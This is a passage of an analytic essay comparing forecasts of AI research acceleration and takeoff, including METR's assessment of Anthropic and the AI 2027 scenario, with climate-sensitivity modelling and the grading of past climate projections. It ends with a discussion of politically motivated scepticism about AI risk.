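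Modellers can also count the feedback twice. The AI Futures Project treats the superexponential trend in time horizons as independent of AI's help with research, and its model includes both. But companies were already using AI in research when they built the recent AIs that METR tested, so the feedback may have caused part of the bend in METR's trend. The forecasters reply that they measure their trend against effective compute instead of calendar time, and that AI's help affects only how fast effective compute grows.

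That works if they know how fast effective compute is growing. Until August they mistakenly calculated its current growth as if people were still doing the research unaided, so they underestimated it. Each doubling of the time horizon then seemed to need less effective compute than it really did, which made the forecast too early.

### Surveys, experiments and coding uplift

AI had little measurable effect on research when Davidson and Houlden made their estimate. There is now much more evidence, but most of it concerns how much AI helps people rather than r.

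People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In an experiment METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026, newer METR data suggested a coding uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

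Surveys give much higher numbers. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment. At Anthropic, 16 employees' estimates of the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and a survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and considered the company's survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

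Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more cautious figure. It suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the speed-up of research labour closer to 1.5 times than to 4. Some of the gap could arise because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding is half the job and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job goes only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast.

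Output is harder to exaggerate than a feeling, but it still needs interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may not hold because AIs can write very long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

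### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment measured how fast Anthropic's AIs were improving instead of how productive its staff were. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

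The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' AIs lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers mostly well-specified tasks. Messier work may therefore not have sped up as much.

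A one-off improvement could account for some of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) showed that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old rate.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic's redactions make this hard to check, but the result is somewhat more credible because it surprised people who had no obvious reason to want it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the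 year.

Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August, it said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers must be getting if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from both software and training compute, so if only software has sped up, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. That requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour under the square-root formula above. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

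The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the square root is an assumption and staff have overestimated AI's help before. The calculation is more useful as a test of how severe the compute bottleneck is. If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour could do much more than double the speed of software progress. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, the most severe bottlenecks are unlikely, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments.

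None of this measures r, because a tenfold increase in research labour would speed up software progress whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The difference would appear later, when progress would keep accelerating if r is 1.2 but begin to fade if it is 0.8. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year of faster progress, with people still doing some of the most important work, is too little to show which will happen.

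### Google's different answer

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, although AI had automated some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

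The two companies may differ. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would make sense if Anthropic were ahead of the rest. But Google's position has become less clear since then. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

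AI can also speed up research considerably without being able to do it alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. That conclusion is compatible with METR's result and means that the fully automated loop in the takeoff equation has not yet started anywhere.

### The climate feedback

Climate scientists start with the warming that doubled carbon dioxide would cause if nothing but the planet's temperature changed. This is ΔT0, about 1.2°C, and it follows from well-understood physics. But warming also changes other things. Warmer air holds more water vapour, ice melts and exposes darker ground or sea, and clouds change. Suppose that these effects together add f degrees for every degree of warming. The total is then

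ΔT = ΔT0 + f·ΔT

which rearranges to

ΔT = ΔT0/(1 − f)

| Feedback strength f | Eventual warming |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |

Raising the feedback factor f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C of warming, raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1°C, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C. Roe and Baker showed in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007) that these growing increments make high values of climate sensitivity hard to exclude. Even if f is equally likely to be above or below its estimate, warming could exceed its own estimate by much more than it could fall short.

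The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives separate values for the main feedbacks. Converted into contributions to f, they are about 0.40 for water vapour and the accompanying change in temperature with height, 0.11 for snow and ice, and 0.13 for clouds. The cloud contribution is by far the least certain and could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.3. That range alone would move the eventual warming from a little over 2°C to about 6°C, so a critic who says clouds could make a large difference to a climate model is right.

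Both feedbacks have a critical value of 1. Warming would run away if the climate feedback factor, f, reached 1, but estimates of f for today's climate are well below that. For AI, the critical value lies in the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, so modellers don't know whether the feedback is above or below it.

### Tuning and the hot models

Climate modellers cannot simulate every cloud, so they tune their models by adjusting free parameters, such as how fast ice crystals fall or how readily clouds mix with the drier air around them. They usually aim first for a realistic energy balance, because a model that absorbs more heat than it emits will warm even without added carbon dioxide. Some groups also check the model against past warming and adjust it again. Hourdin and colleagues described these practices in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017) and urged modelling groups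 to document them better.

Steven Koonin, who wrote the 2025 Energy Department report with four others, emphasizes this in his book *Unsettled* (2021). He compares the German group's choice of a climate sensitivity of about 3°C to "cooking the books". He also points out that models disagree about the Earth's average temperature by about 3°C, which is more than the warming scientists use them to explain.

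A model's match with past warming is weaker evidence if the model was tuned. But models differ in their sensitivity, which they wouldn't if modellers generally tuned them to give the accepted value. Models also differ in the average temperature they give. This is a flaw, but it matters less than it seems to, because a model's warming depends only weakly on its starting temperature.

Climate scientists found a more damaging problem themselves. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) compared 27 latest-generation models and found that ten had sensitivities above 4.5°C, mainly because of how they treated clouds outside the tropics. Many of the most sensitive models also overestimated the warming of recent decades.

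Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner (2020) then tested one of them, an American model with a sensitivity above 5°C, by simulating the climate of about 50 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was much higher. The model produced temperatures above 55°C on tropical land, too hot for plants to photosynthesise, though fossils show that plants grew there.

For its 2021 assessment, the IPCC therefore stopped treating the plain average of the models as its best estimate of future warming, and combined them with observed warming and its separate estimate of climate sensitivity. Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Climate Simulations: Recognize the 'Hot Model' Problem* (2022) against averaging all the models equally, as many studies of climate impacts were still doing. The contrarians are right that some models predict too much warming, but mainstream scientists had already published this finding and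 given those models less weight. Climate scientists could check their models against observed warming, whereas takeoff modellers have no past takeoff to check theirs against.

### How well the evidence limits f and r

In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood and colleagues combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. They estimated a two-thirds probability that the sensitivity is between 2.6°C and 3.9°C. A mistake about clouds in the feedback studies has little effect on estimates of how cold the last ice age was, so a value that fits all three kinds of evidence is much more credible than a value that fits only one.

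Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher who has long argued for lower values, disputes the result. In *Objectively Combining Climate Sensitivity Evidence* (2022), he reworked the same analysis with different statistics and some newer data, and got a substantially lower central estimate of 2.16°C. Even that estimate implies an f of about 0.44, so the feedbacks would still add nearly a degree to the 1.2°C.

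Evidence about r doesn't yet combine in this way. Estimates from past software progress depend on how researchers count effort. Staff surveys and the acceleration at Anthropic measure something else, and outsiders can turn the acceleration into a figure for research labour only by assuming a value for σ. All of this evidence also comes from a period when people were still directing the research. Measurements of σ inside an AI company, along with a few more years of data on whether progress keeps accelerating, could narrow the range considerably, but if r is well above 1, much of the takeoff may have happened by then.

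## Comparing forecasts with what happened

To judge an old forecast fairly, one needs to know when the forecaster made it, how much uncertainty they gave and what inputs they assumed. The date matters because reproducing temperatures already on record is much easier than predicting new ones. The uncertainty matters because a forecast of "2030, give or take five years" hasn't failed if the event comes in 2033.

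When people compare a forecast with what happened, they most often overlook the inputs. Climate modellers calculate how much the Earth will warm for a given forcing, but they have to assume how much coal people will burn. Dividing the warming by the change in forcing separates errors in the model's physics from errors in the assumed emissions. Suppose a model predicted 0.9°C of warming from an extra 2.4 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from an extra 1.6. The forecast was 50% too high, but the warming per watt was 0.375°C in both cases, so the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

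### Seventeen climate projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) applied this test in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They collected 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, from 14 models. They compared each projection only with temperatures observed after its publication, up to 2017, using five temperature records.

Ten of the 17 projections agreed with the observed warming, within the margin of error. When the researchers compared the warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 agreed. They found no sign that the models as a group overestimated or underestimated warming.

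The 17 projections are not all independent, since five come from two papers by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen. The newest projections could be checked against only about a decade of temperatures, and the margin of error on a ten-year trend is wide. The older ones are more impressive because some date from the early 1970s, when the world had not warmed noticeably for decades, so the modelers could not have got the answer by extending a recent trend.

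People argue most about Hansen's 1988 forecast, which had three scenarios. In scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions kept growing exponentially, in B they grew more slowly, and in C the forcing stopped rising after 2000. Hansen called B the most plausible, but it predicted about 50% more warming by 2017 than occurred.

Most of the error came from the inputs. Hansen had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that governments agreed to restrict in 1987. After correcting for this, Hausfather and colleagues found that the model's response was consistent with observations. The model was probably still somewhat too sensitive, with a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, just above the IPCC's current likely range. But thirty years of warming is a weak test of climate sensitivity because the oceans take centuries to warm fully.

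In 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels showed Congress a version of Hansen's graph with only scenario A on it, and argued that the forecast had failed badly. He left out the scenario that Hansen considered most likely, which made the failure look much larger than it was.

The correction for forcing can be abused too. Reporting only the corrected figure would be misleading, because scenario B gave a wrong answer to anyone who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be, whatever the reason for the error. The "actual" forcing is also partly an estimate, especially for the small particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight. Reporting both figures, as Hausfather and colleagues did, lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

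Working climate scientists keep these comparisons up to date on their website, RealClimate. In the record heat of 2023 and 2024, surface temperatures reached or exceeded the average of the models that the IPCC used in 2013. Those models had warmed too fast between 1998 and 2012. The recent heat weakens the old complaint that they overstate surface warming, although two hot years at the end of a record can make the models look more accurate than they are, just as one hot year at the start made them look less accurate.

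### Christy's graph

Contrarians usually prefer a different comparison. John Christy, one of the five people who wrote the 2025 Energy Department report, has shown Congress versions of one graph for years. In the 2016 version, a single line showing the average of 102 model runs rises much faster than the satellite and weather-balloon measurements. Christy said that the atmosphere warmed about two and a half times as fast in the models as in the real world.

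The graph covers the middle of the troposphere, the layer of air where weather happens, and not the surface. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist and one of Hausfather's co-authors, criticised how Christy had drawn it:

- Christy lined up the curves at the start, in 1979. If two trends differ by 0.1°C per decade, a graph drawn this way has a gap of 0.37°C after 37 years. Lining them up on their average over the whole period would halve the gap at the end.
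- The average of 102 runs smooths away natural fluctuations such as El Niño, but the Earth has only one history. Even if every model were perfect, the real temperature would wander above and below that average.
- The graph had no error bars, either for the spread between models or for the uncertainty in the measurements.

Christy correctly answered that the choice of baseline doesn't change the trends. The graph exaggerated the discrepancy, but the discrepancy was real. Schmidt's own version, which compared trends directly and included the spread, still placed the satellite measurements near the bottom of the model range.

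In *Comparing Tropospheric Warming in Climate Models and Satellite Data*, Santer and colleagues (2017) calculated how much of the gap between modelled and measured warming was real. Satellite measurements of the troposphere pick up some signal from the stratosphere above, which is cooling. Subtracting the same cooling from two warming trends raises the ratio between them. For example, trends of 0.25 and 0.15 have a ratio of about 1.7, but subtracting 0.05 from each raises it to 2. Christy had told Congress in 2015 that the models were warming three times too fast. Removing the stratospheric signal and using the newest satellite data reduced that ratio to about 1.7. Santer and colleagues attributed part of the remaining gap to natural variation and to errors in the forcing assumed for the years after 2000.

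The measurements have also had errors. In the 1990s, Christy and Roy Spencer's satellite record showed almost no warming. Other scientists then found that Christy and Spencer had not allowed for the satellites losing height, and later that they had wrongly corrected for gradual changes in the time of day when the satellites passed over. Fixing each error increased the warming shown in the record.

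The remaining gap is a real fault in the models. Ross McKitrick and Christy reported in 2020 that all 38 of the latest-generation models they examined had warmed faster than the observations in this part of the atmosphere. The IPCC accepted in its 2021 assessment that models overestimate warming high in the tropical atmosphere by at least 0.1°C per decade, partly because they get the pattern of ocean warming wrong. This is a good reason to distrust the models' results for that region, but a much weaker reason to distrust their results for global surface warming, which they have predicted well.

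The argument continued in 2026, when Schmidt wrote on RealClimate about Spencer's "poor practices" in comparing models with observations. In August the site's contributors reported that a new paper had undermined what the Energy Department's five critics wrote about the stratosphere. The posts' mocking titles won't persuade anyone who thinks climate scientists argue out of loyalty to their side, but anyone can download the models' output and the satellite data and check the comparisons.

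### How the forecasters grade AI 2027

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it is a single story with no error bars, and many of the things it describes have no agreed measurement. But it contains dated, numerical predictions, and its authors have revisited them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events are on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and they repeated that figure in April. Progress at a steady 65% would stretch every wait in the scenario:

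actual wait = predicted wait / pace

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, it would begin at about 32 months and end at about 51, or the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. Allowing for slower expected growth in computing power and staff moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even these are earlier than 2031, Lifland's median forecast for AI at the level of top experts when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario therefore did poorly by this measure, though a 65% pace is no surprise to Lifland, who helped write it.

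The individual grades vary a lot:

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| AIs score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| Time horizons grow fast enough for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead, at 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
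| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Nought to two months |

Separating input errors from model errors, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate models, gives a mixed result for the AI scenario. Computing power had mostly grown as the scenario assumed, so a shortage of it can't explain most of the delay. The largest training run may be an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that no company had done one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which would be an input error, but companies keep the size of their training runs secret. Climate scientists can correct for input errors because they have a published record of carbon dioxide and methane, but AI forecasters have no comparable record.

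### The problem with grading oneself

Much of the grade depends on how the authors chose to combine the 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The authors' choice is sensible, since seven predictions about one subject shouldn't outweigh everything else, and it is to their credit that they used the less flattering figure.

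The time-horizon prediction also has two valid scores. It scores 1.04 against a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, which means progress was about on time. Against the mistaken curve on the graph that most people saw, it scores 0.66, which means progress was about a third behind.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check of the SWE-bench prediction, rated it more favorably than the authors did. It credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September, and called the forecast about a month late and "remarkably close". The higher scores come from letting the AI make several attempts and submitting the best. But *AI 2027* came out in April, so a month's delay on a prediction for August means progress was about a fifth slower than predicted. Forecasts a few months ahead are also the easiest kind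 to get nearly right, and some of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were already true when its authors published it, as they admit about one of them.

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. Lifland and colleagues had new data, but they had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The benchmark prediction had been one of the worst misses. There is a case for dropping old predictions when estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a much weaker one when judging how well the forecasters did. The new figure therefore shouldn't be read as an improved score on the same set of predictions.

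The forecasters openly acknowledged errors in the scenario's account of 2026. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring chips an overriding priority. The leading companies had not secured themselves against their own AI agents, so the forecasters doubted that these companies had reached the level of security described. The public cared much less about AI than predicted, by the chosen survey measure, which was the largest numerical error. The forecasters were more accurate about the gap between China and the United States. They had predicted about six months, and one analysis estimated about seven.

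The hardest grade to interpret is for software uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. In both gradings, its pace was far below that of most other predictions, mainly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they first put uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 by December, but later decided the true figures were 1.0 and 1.3. Uplift would have risen by as much as they predicted, but measured from their original estimate, it would not have risen at all.

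Three months later, the same quantity had moved from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Uplift may have risen that quickly, but the reversal also came partly from replacing the forecasters' guesses with METR's estimate. The grade therefore depends as much on how uplift is measured as on the accuracy of the forecast.

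This is the most important item on the list because the feedback from AI to AI research drives the scenario after 2026. Most of the other predictions cover a period for which people who expect a takeoff and people who don't would forecast similar things. Getting those predictions right is some evidence that the forecasters understand AI, but it hardly tests the disputed part of the scenario.

### The forecasts moved later, then earlier

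The forecast dates have changed often. The table gives the median date for two milestones. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which these forecasters define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second is the Automated Coder, which they expect to arrive earlier. The AGI forecasts up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

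| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
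| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November 2026, the group moved its forecast for replacing human researchers to 2027 and gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This is close to Kokotajlo's original forecast, a median of 2027 for AGI, which he held from late 2022 until February 2025.

These changes are smaller than the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. The rows also aren't perfectly comparable. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if companies moved as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing them down. Before that, it was unclear whether its dates allowed for delays by companies or governments.

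Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after corrections to the old model and METR's experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. The move to 2035 came from early results of the model that the group rebuilt in December 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April 2026 change mainly to faster growth in time horizons, an impressive new Anthropic model and the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after release.

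### A most likely year set against a median

In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date. But they compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one, and those two figures can differ by years even within a single forecast.

A forecast of when something will happen usually has a long tail, because an event can be decades late but can't be decades early. The tail pulls the median later than the most likely date. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

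most likely wait = median wait × e^(−σ²)

With σ at 0.7, the most likely wait is 61% of the median. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of mid-2028 would then correspond to a most likely date in early 2027, and his January 2026 median of December 2030 to one in early 2029. The forecast therefore moved by about two years if we compare the most likely dates, or two and a half if we compare the medians. Mixing the two measures, by comparing the old most likely date with the new median, gives a shift of nearly four years.

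Several newspapers also wrongly attributed results based on Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo, whose dates were earlier. The project's website displayed those results by default. It identified the settings as Lifland's, but the AI Futures Project has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's to avoid confusion.

The forecasters share some of the blame. They named the scenario "AI 2027" and described it as their best guess, and they concede that they did not give their old medians much prominence. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025, *AI 2027*).

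The error persisted after it was corrected. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still presented a move from 2027 to 2034 as Kokotajlo's current view, although he had brought his forecasts forward twice by then.

### Marcus's postponement

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI companies oversell their products, treated this as conclusive. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained that he had been misled. His colleague David Sacks had already declared that forecasts of a rapid takeoff had failed.

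Some of what Marcus wrote was right. He had argued from the start that events would almost certainly not follow the scenario exactly, which is true of any story with that much detail. He was also right that Kokotajlo by then gave slightly less than even odds to AGI before 2030.

But on the same bell curve as above, a forecaster with a median of mid-2030 would still give about a 30% chance of AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo had gone from thinking this more likely than not to thinking it fairly likely, and nothing he wrote supports "never was". Marcus needed evidence for that claim other than a change in someone else's forecast.

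Kokotajlo's group has since reversed the postponement, which shows the risk of treating one revision as conclusive. If his move to 2030 was good evidence against a takeoff in 2027, the reversal a year later must be good evidence for one, and Marcus is unlikely to accept that. The reversal doesn't prove Marcus wrong about AGI, because 2027 hasn't happened yet and the newest forecast could also fail.

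Forecasts by other people give little support to the idea that AI enthusiasts were wildly too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but these forecasts were all on record before the results came in.

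### What a moving forecast shows

Changing a forecast is not necessarily a fault. Someone who gets surprising news and keeps the same date is ignoring the news. A median can even move later without any news. If an event has the same chance of happening each month until it occurs, with a median wait of three years, then after a year in which it doesn't happen the median wait is still three years, and the predicted date is one year later. A delay is therefore not always a failure, though this effect explains little of what happened to *AI 2027*, which never forecast AGI for 2025.

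The pattern of a forecaster's revisions can be more revealing. A forecaster who expects to raise the odds next month should raise them today, so revisions should be about equally likely to go either way. A long run in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is too slow to accept bad news or started out biased. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and then his forecasts moved earlier three times. Four moves in a row are weak evidence of either problem, especially since the last two of those four partly reflected the same new model. Estimates of climate sensitivity have been far steadier. A US panel gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC's current best estimate of 3°C is the midpoint of that range.

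The reason for a revision matters most. When Lifland changed a date because of a coding error, the old model had been wrong whether or not AI later sped up. When the forecasters moved the Automated Coder date earlier because time horizons had grown quickly, they were updating on new data, as they should. The November 2026 revision counts heavily against the model, because it had given the observed acceleration less than a 4% chance. This time the model had underestimated the speed of progress.

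It also casts doubt on a sign of reliability that the forecasters cited in August. They had estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and found it encouraging that the dates were similar. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Three months later they had to explain an acceleration that had surprised all of them.

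For the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't match the 1.7-fold acceleration. In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that can replace human researchers is February 2027. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence, but it relies on the unusual runs of a model whose typical runs have just failed. The forecasters looked for the reason the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so they also extended several simpler trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Some of those trends ignore further speed-up from AI, which would make their dates too late. One relies on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which could make its date too early.

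*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people have changed their minds too quickly. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's report in an earlier explanation of it, but now suspects that a larger supply of computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. If so, the August forecast was wrong partly because of its inputs, as Hansen's was with methane, and the feedback is weaker than the new forecast assumes. Tadepalli also points out that METR measured progress in automating AI research. Many people who expect AGI to take decades never doubted that such automation could happen soon. They expect the delay to come afterwards, when AIs need data and practice in fields where nobody can check the answer automatically. None of the forecasts that can be checked so far tests that expectation.

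## Who gains from doubt about AI models

A forecast that nobody can check yet is easy to attack, and some people have reasons to attack it that are unrelated to whether it is right. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, argued that people could attack forecasts of superintelligence for such reasons. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and wrote the paper almost seven years before *AI 2027* came out.

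### Baum's prediction

Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. He acknowledged that one statement can serve both aims. He had in mind the tobacco companies' method of protecting a profitable product from regulation by telling officials and the public that experts hadn't settled whether it was dangerous.

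In 2018, Baum found only weak signs that scepticism about superintelligence was politically motivated. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they mostly didn't attack the people they disagreed with. Of 45 projects then working towards AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Some AI researchers did seem to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after its early promises failed. A few executives, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, had also expressed scepticism, but that doesn't establish their motives.

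Baum still thought that a campaign would work unusually well if someone started one:

- Many of the people who understand AI best build it for a living. Baum compared this to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer.
- Plenty of computer scientists were already sceptical without anyone paying them, so a company could quote experts who had no ties to industry.
- Climate projections start from fairly simple physics. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on ideas about intelligence, so researchers will find it harder to agree.
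- Some of the companies also run social networks and search engines, which could help them influence public opinion.

The third point has held up well, since researchers still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The first has not turned out as Baum feared, because some of the people who build AI now give some of the loudest warnings about it. Baum had also allowed that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work.

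### Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

The best-known political use of doubt about takeoff came in August 2025, when David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the whole post under the heading *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks argued that these narratives depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI would improve itself and leave the others behind. But the leading AIs had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different AIs were good at different things. He wrote that such overtaking "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".

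Sacks was partly right. *AI 2027* had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead was two months at most. But the scenario's takeoff doesn't begin until early 2027. Sacks declared the forecast wrong almost a year and a half before then, when the absence of a takeoff was little evidence about whether one would happen.

A close race also tells us less about a takeoff than Sacks assumed. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one g months ahead, and that ability doubles every d months. The leader's AI is then more capable by a factor of

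2^(g/d)

If ability doubles every four months, a company with a two-month lead is ahead by a factor of 1.4, and the companies look evenly matched. If ability starts doubling every two weeks, the same lead becomes a factor of about 20. Rivals might copy the leader and close the gap, so Sacks could be right that no single company would end up in control. But that wouldn't show that the feedback is weak, because it could be strong at several companies at once.

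Sacks also wrote that AIs were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and verify the results. The point about objectives doesn't affect takeoff models much, because a company can tell its AIs to do AI research. Verification matters more, because having people check every step would limit how fast the loop can run. The verification argument was the most promising one in the post, but Sacks used it to reassure people about jobs.

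Sacks hedged in the post by writing that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which is hard to reconcile with announcing that the forecasts "were wrong".

Sacks moved quickly from this evidence to policy. He wrote that competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race" and that the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that would use safety work as a cover for censorship. He also wanted more American companies to release open-source AIs. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* directed its readers to the White House's AI Action Plan, published less than three weeks earlier. Anyone who accepted the argument had less reason to want federal limits on AI, which the administration already opposed.

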